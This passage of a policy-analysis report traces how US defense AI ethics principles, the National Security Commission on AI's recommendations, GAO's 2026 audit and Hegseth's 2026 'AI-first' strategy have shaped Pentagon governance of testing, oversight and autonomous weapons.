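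The Commission concluded that agencies could not yet answer the question well. Traditional testing did not provide enough assurance, agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness, and "an entirely new type" of testing was needed. The Commission also saw a shortage of people, with only the Pentagon having a dedicated official for Responsible AI. Employees at other national security agencies usually did the job part-time and voluntarily. The Commission recommended a full-time senior official in every department critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. A footnote adds to the earlier advice on monitoring, cautioning that monitoring tools also need protection because an enemy could use them to spy on a system or tamper with it.

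The chapter makes a practical case for all this. The Commission wrote that if AI systems are unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. This argument gives even officials with little interest in ethics a reason to follow the practices. But it does not cover systems that work as intended and are still objectionable, such as an accurate surveillance program that targets people who have done nothing wrong.

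Chapter 8 of the final report covers privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The Pentagon's five principles do not mention privacy, so Horvitz and colleagues relied on the Constitution, federal law and the intelligence agencies' separate principles. The chapter therefore drew less on the Defense Innovation Board's work than any other part of the report. It proposed public assessments of the risks of AI systems, better ways for people to seek redress, and a stronger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog.

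### Autonomous weapons

In Chapter 4 the Commission answered the question about autonomous weapons that it had postponed in 2019. It concluded that these weapons could have substantial military and "even humanitarian" benefits, and that the United States should work with allies and competitors to reduce the strategic risks. It opposed a global treaty banning them, arguing that existing Pentagon procedures could keep them safe and lawful if a human commander or operator authorized their use. Those procedures include Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that the Board had also drawn on. The Commission also expected that a ban would be hard to define and verify, and that Russia and China would probably not honor it.

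In 2019 the commissioners had acknowledged that some technologists and ethicists wanted the United States to slow down or give up military AI because they feared a catastrophic accident or instability in a crisis, and thought it immoral to turn AI into a weapon. The commissioners replied that safe and reliable AI could make warfare more discriminating and so reduce civilian casualties. This is a serious answer to people who worry about the number of deaths, but it does not address the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill, however accurate it is.

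The Commission's reliance on Pentagon procedures is also hard to reconcile with its findings on testing. Directive 3000.09 protects people only if testers can establish how a weapon will behave, and in Chapter 7 the Commission wrote that traditional testing could not give that assurance for AI. The two positions are consistent only if the Pentagon refuses to field AI weapons until it has better tests.

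The Commission was open to some agreements that would be hard to verify. In 2019 it was considering an agreement with Russia and China not to let AI authorize a nuclear launch, and it thought a shared understanding might be worthwhile even if nobody could verify it. The final report recommended seeking such commitments. The Commission probably treated a ban on autonomous weapons differently because the ban would take away something it wanted the military to have, while the United States would give up nothing by promising to reserve launch decisions for humans, which was already American policy.

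### The two sets of recommendations

Both bodies asked for a steering committee, but for different purposes. The Board wanted senior officials to check that AI projects were consistent with the principles. The committee that the Commission proposed in March 2020 would identify threats, choose technologies, direct money to them and change policies that slowed innovation. The deputy secretary of defense would chair it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Commission took as its precedent a 2014 Pentagon panel chaired by the holders of the same three offices. Robert Work, the Commission's vice chairman, was deputy secretary at the time.

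The two bodies agreed on testing, but the Commission was more specific. The Board had called for new facilities and procedures, and the Commission recommended a common testing framework, test ranges that were partly virtual, and separate facilities for trying out commercial products. Its final report also called for continuous testing and asked NIST to provide standards and performance measures and update them regularly.

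The Board and the Commission also gave similar advice on training. The Board wanted to educate people of all ranks. The Commission proposed spending $20 million on annual mandatory AI training at the Pentagon and including ethics in general AI courses. Operators would learn what false positives and false negatives are, and would take refresher courses when engineers retrained a model or a unit took it somewhere unfamiliar. On training, the Commission may also have influenced the Board, whose 2019 personnel plan had used the Commission's workforce model.

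The Commission used the Board's work mostly as background. Its March 2020 memo lists the Board's study of software purchasing among earlier reviews of the Pentagon's problems. Horvitz and colleagues cited the Board's supporting document for its account of the more than 10,000 military and civilian lawyers who advise the Pentagon on legal compliance. Neither citation concerns the Board's twelve ethics recommendations.

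The Board had proposed a single taxonomy of AI uses. The Key Considerations instead call for a risk assessment of each system and a thorough review of the most sensitive ones. The Commission let agencies choose how to assess risk, so two agencies could follow its advice and still disagree about which systems needed a thorough review.

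## What the Pentagon did with the principles after 2021

### Six tenets and 64 tasks

In a memo issued on May 26, 2021, about twelve weeks after the Commission delivered its final report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told the Pentagon how to carry out the adopted principles. She repeated the principles in full and applied them to AI of any scale, including autonomous systems, in combat or in offices. She called the approach Responsible AI and organized it under six "foundational tenets".

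The tenets mostly concern management. Hicks wanted oversight at every level, risk management throughout a product's life, cooperation with allies and companies, and a trained workforce. She also wanted Responsible AI included in the formal requirements the military writes before it buys a system. For "warfighter trust", the most technical tenet, she wanted a testing framework that combined real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.

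Hicks gave a new Responsible AI Working Council, made up of colonels and civilians of similar rank, 150 days to finish a detailed plan. The plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, was due in October 2021 but did not appear until 2022. That March, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2022) described the department as still "wrestling with how to institutionalize" the idea.

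The Pathway contains 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, and assigns each to an office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC in 2022, writes guidance and policy. The armed services and defense agencies carry out most of the work and have to find the staff for it themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was to designate or hire Responsible AI leads.

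Neither the principles nor the tenets have the force of a formal Pentagon regulation. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that people building AI understood that the tenets were important, but that Hicks's document was a memo and "not a department instruction".

### How much came from the Commission

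Hicks did not mention the Commission. Her testing framework resembles the Commission's advice to monitor systems continuously and show operators how certain a result is. The Responsible AI leads are similar to the full-time officials the Commission wanted in each armed service. She also counted privacy and civil liberties among the department's ethical commitments, and the Commission's final report had a chapter on them. Some influence is therefore plausible. But the JAIC had already run its own Responsible AI training pilot, and the Board had asked for better testing and training in 2019, so Hicks's staff could have reached the same ideas without the Commission.

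The Commission's documented influence came through Congress. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had sponsored the Commission's creation, worked to put several of its interim recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Two sections of that act concern ethics. Section 233 created a board of advisers for the JAIC, whose duties included ethical questions. Section 235 gave the Secretary 180 days to assess whether the department had the expertise and resources to buy ethically developed AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), Alka Patel, the JAIC's ethics chief, welcomed both sections as support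 for putting the principles into practice. It is less clear whether either section began as a Commission recommendation.

The following year's act made the link explicit. Defense Daily reported that Langevin and Stefanik had sponsored provisions that the Commission had directly recommended. The enacted text in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* also required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year for two years on each of the Commission's recommendations about the department. The Secretary had to say whether the Pentagon would carry out each one, and then either give a timeline and the resources needed or justify refusing. The Secretary also had to justify any claim that the Pentagon was already doing the work under another name.

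Section 247 required the Pentagon to respond to the Commission, but not to agree with it. A later provision required the White House budget office to consider the Commission's work when advising civilian agencies on AI. Stanford HAI's *Summary AI Provisions National Defense Authorization Act 2023* lists that provision among the parts of the act that do not concern the Pentagon. None of these provisions links a particular tenet or line of effort to a practice in the Key Considerations.

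### What the auditors found

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, including Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and all the armed services under the Pentagon. Each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, thought the real number was higher. GAO warned against generalizing from the ten projects it surveyed.

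All ten respondents had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet, and nine had set up or started to set up an oversight body. But four told GAO that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of their system after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would do it.

Six respondents had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four had identified none. The Commission's practices require looking for risks, so finding some is not necessarily a bad sign, and the four who found none may have looked less hard. The missing requirements are more worrying, because monitoring depends on them. Czyz noted, however, that some of the projects were at an early stage.

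Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites two comments from the survey, taken from the full GAO report, that point to practical obstacles. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms. This is a direct problem for the traceable principle, which requires methods and data sources to be open to audit.

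The office meant to help with such problems was understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but only three had been filled by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The Board had wanted whoever oversaw the principles to report to the Deputy Secretary.

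Hicks's Working Council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight structure struggled to find out how other parts of the department were handling Responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes these gaps and reports GAO's finding that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026.

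GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that the CDAO deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by October 22, NPR reported. Its response to an earlier GAO report suggests that agreement may not lead to quick action. That report had asked the CDAO for a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The Pentagon partially agreed, said it would need more money, and had sent GAO no further information a year after submitting its plan.

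### The January 2026 strategy

The survey ended nearly five months before Pete Hegseth changed the department's AI strategy, so the change cannot explain the answers. In a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one to build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He did not name or rescind the five principles.

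Parts of the strategy fit the principles and the Commission's practices well. Each of the seven projects has a single accountable leader, and users are to give feedback within days. Program managers must buy systems with documented, replaceable parts, which should make faulty components easier to isolate, as the Board wanted.

The strategy fits less well with the Commission's advice on testing, which was that engineers should repeat their tests after every update. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Thirty days may be plenty for a model that summarizes documents, but it leaves little time to find out what has changed in one that feeds targets to other systems.

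Hegseth also called for eliminating "blockers" in several areas, including data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, for example by buying more test ranges and sharing results between offices, which the Commission would have approved of. It could also mean treating testing itself as an obstacle. His sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading.

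A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The five principles are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them for a project. It could apparently also waive Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, but under the defense act for fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving that directive and give its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

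The strategy's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it, but Hegseth did not define the term. He ranked the two risks once for the whole department, whereas the Board and the Commission had both wanted officials to weigh the risks of each use separately, with more assurance where more was at stake. His ranking is easy to defend for an office assistant whose mistakes a clerk can correct but much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets, and it does not distinguish between the two.

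### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth devoted one section of the memo to "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". He barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

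He was blunter in a speech at SpaceX's Texas launch site on January 12. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He grouped equitable AI with "DEI and social justice infusions" and said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

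One of the five principles, "Equitable," commits the department to minimizing unintended bias, which has little to do with what Hegseth was attacking. A classifier that wrongly flags civilian trucks more often in cities than in deserts has an unintended bias and is also inaccurate, so Hegseth's demand for factual accuracy could preserve some of the principle under another name. But an objectivity benchmark designed for chatbots would not detect that fault, and an official who had heard only the speech might think that checking for bias was no longer welcome.

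Hegseth's definition covers truthfulness, security and legality. It omits the principles' requirements for auditable records and for the ability to switch a system off. The law may already require some of this, since a commander may need to be able to stop an attack to protect civilians. But Hicks had described the principles as additions to the existing legal framework, so legality alone is a lower standard.

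The "any lawful use" clause removes an outside check on the Pentagon by limiting what a seller can forbid, but it does not release the Pentagon from its own policies. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over contract terms, and Basumallik and colleagues wrote that Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argued that the Pentagon was moving too slowly. He said it had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". He blamed layers of committees that "coordinated but never decided", and contractors who delivered systems years late at ten times the proper cost. In his view the country that learns fastest will win, so the military should try things early, fail and improve. He also argued that AI models were becoming "more robust every day", which means that troops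 who wait for an approved model may end up with a less reliable one.

This argument has some merit. The Working Council went months without meeting, which did not make any AI system safer. The Commission had also worried in 2019 about the harm that holding back could do. Speed was not a new goal either. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had also emphasized rapid adoption of commercial models.

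Defense One mainly criticized the new strategy for leaving out ethics and casting suspicion on the idea of responsibility. It argued that "any lawful use" would hold AI only to the general legal standard for using force, while the department's older preference for "meaningful human control" remained in place, so commanders might interpret the rules differently or ignore them. It called this the kind of discrepancy that the "conspicuously absent" ethics principles were meant to address. The worry about confusion is fair, but Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not "meaningful human control". A weapon can meet that standard while operating autonomously if a person has assessed the situation and decided to deploy it.

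Other critics argue that responsibility and speed are compatible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows whether a system works and helps operators learn its limits. The Pathway had similarly presented Responsible AI in 2022 as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. If that is right, cutting back on tests could slow the military down later, once units discover that they cannot rely on the systems they have received.

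Basumallik and colleagues pointed to a conflict with Congress. The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and to weigh the benefits of reducing risks against the drawbacks of slowing development. They took Hegseth's statement that speed wins as a sign that the department would favor speed, and they urged Congress to check that the analysis was rigorous.

### Where the principles stand

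Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo but set no deadline for it. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy staff planned to write new policies or adjust old ones to follow executive branch guidance. They were testing AI uses against current rules to find gaps and safety problems. In October 2026 GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements the five principles, but noted that Hegseth's strategy had "clarified" the term. The department therefore has two definitions that officials can cite.

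The White House has since pushed in the same direction as Hegseth. On June 5, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews from then on. It also directed agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

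In October the Pentagon's contracting policy chief sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI that is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance supported Trump's directives. It covers the same subject as the objectivity benchmarks Hegseth had ordered in January, but that does not establish that his order led to it.

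In the 2026 defense act, Congress required a team led by the CDAO to develop by June 2027 a standard way of assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, much as the Board proposed with its taxonomy in 2019. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool used by a few dozen specialists could be exempt.
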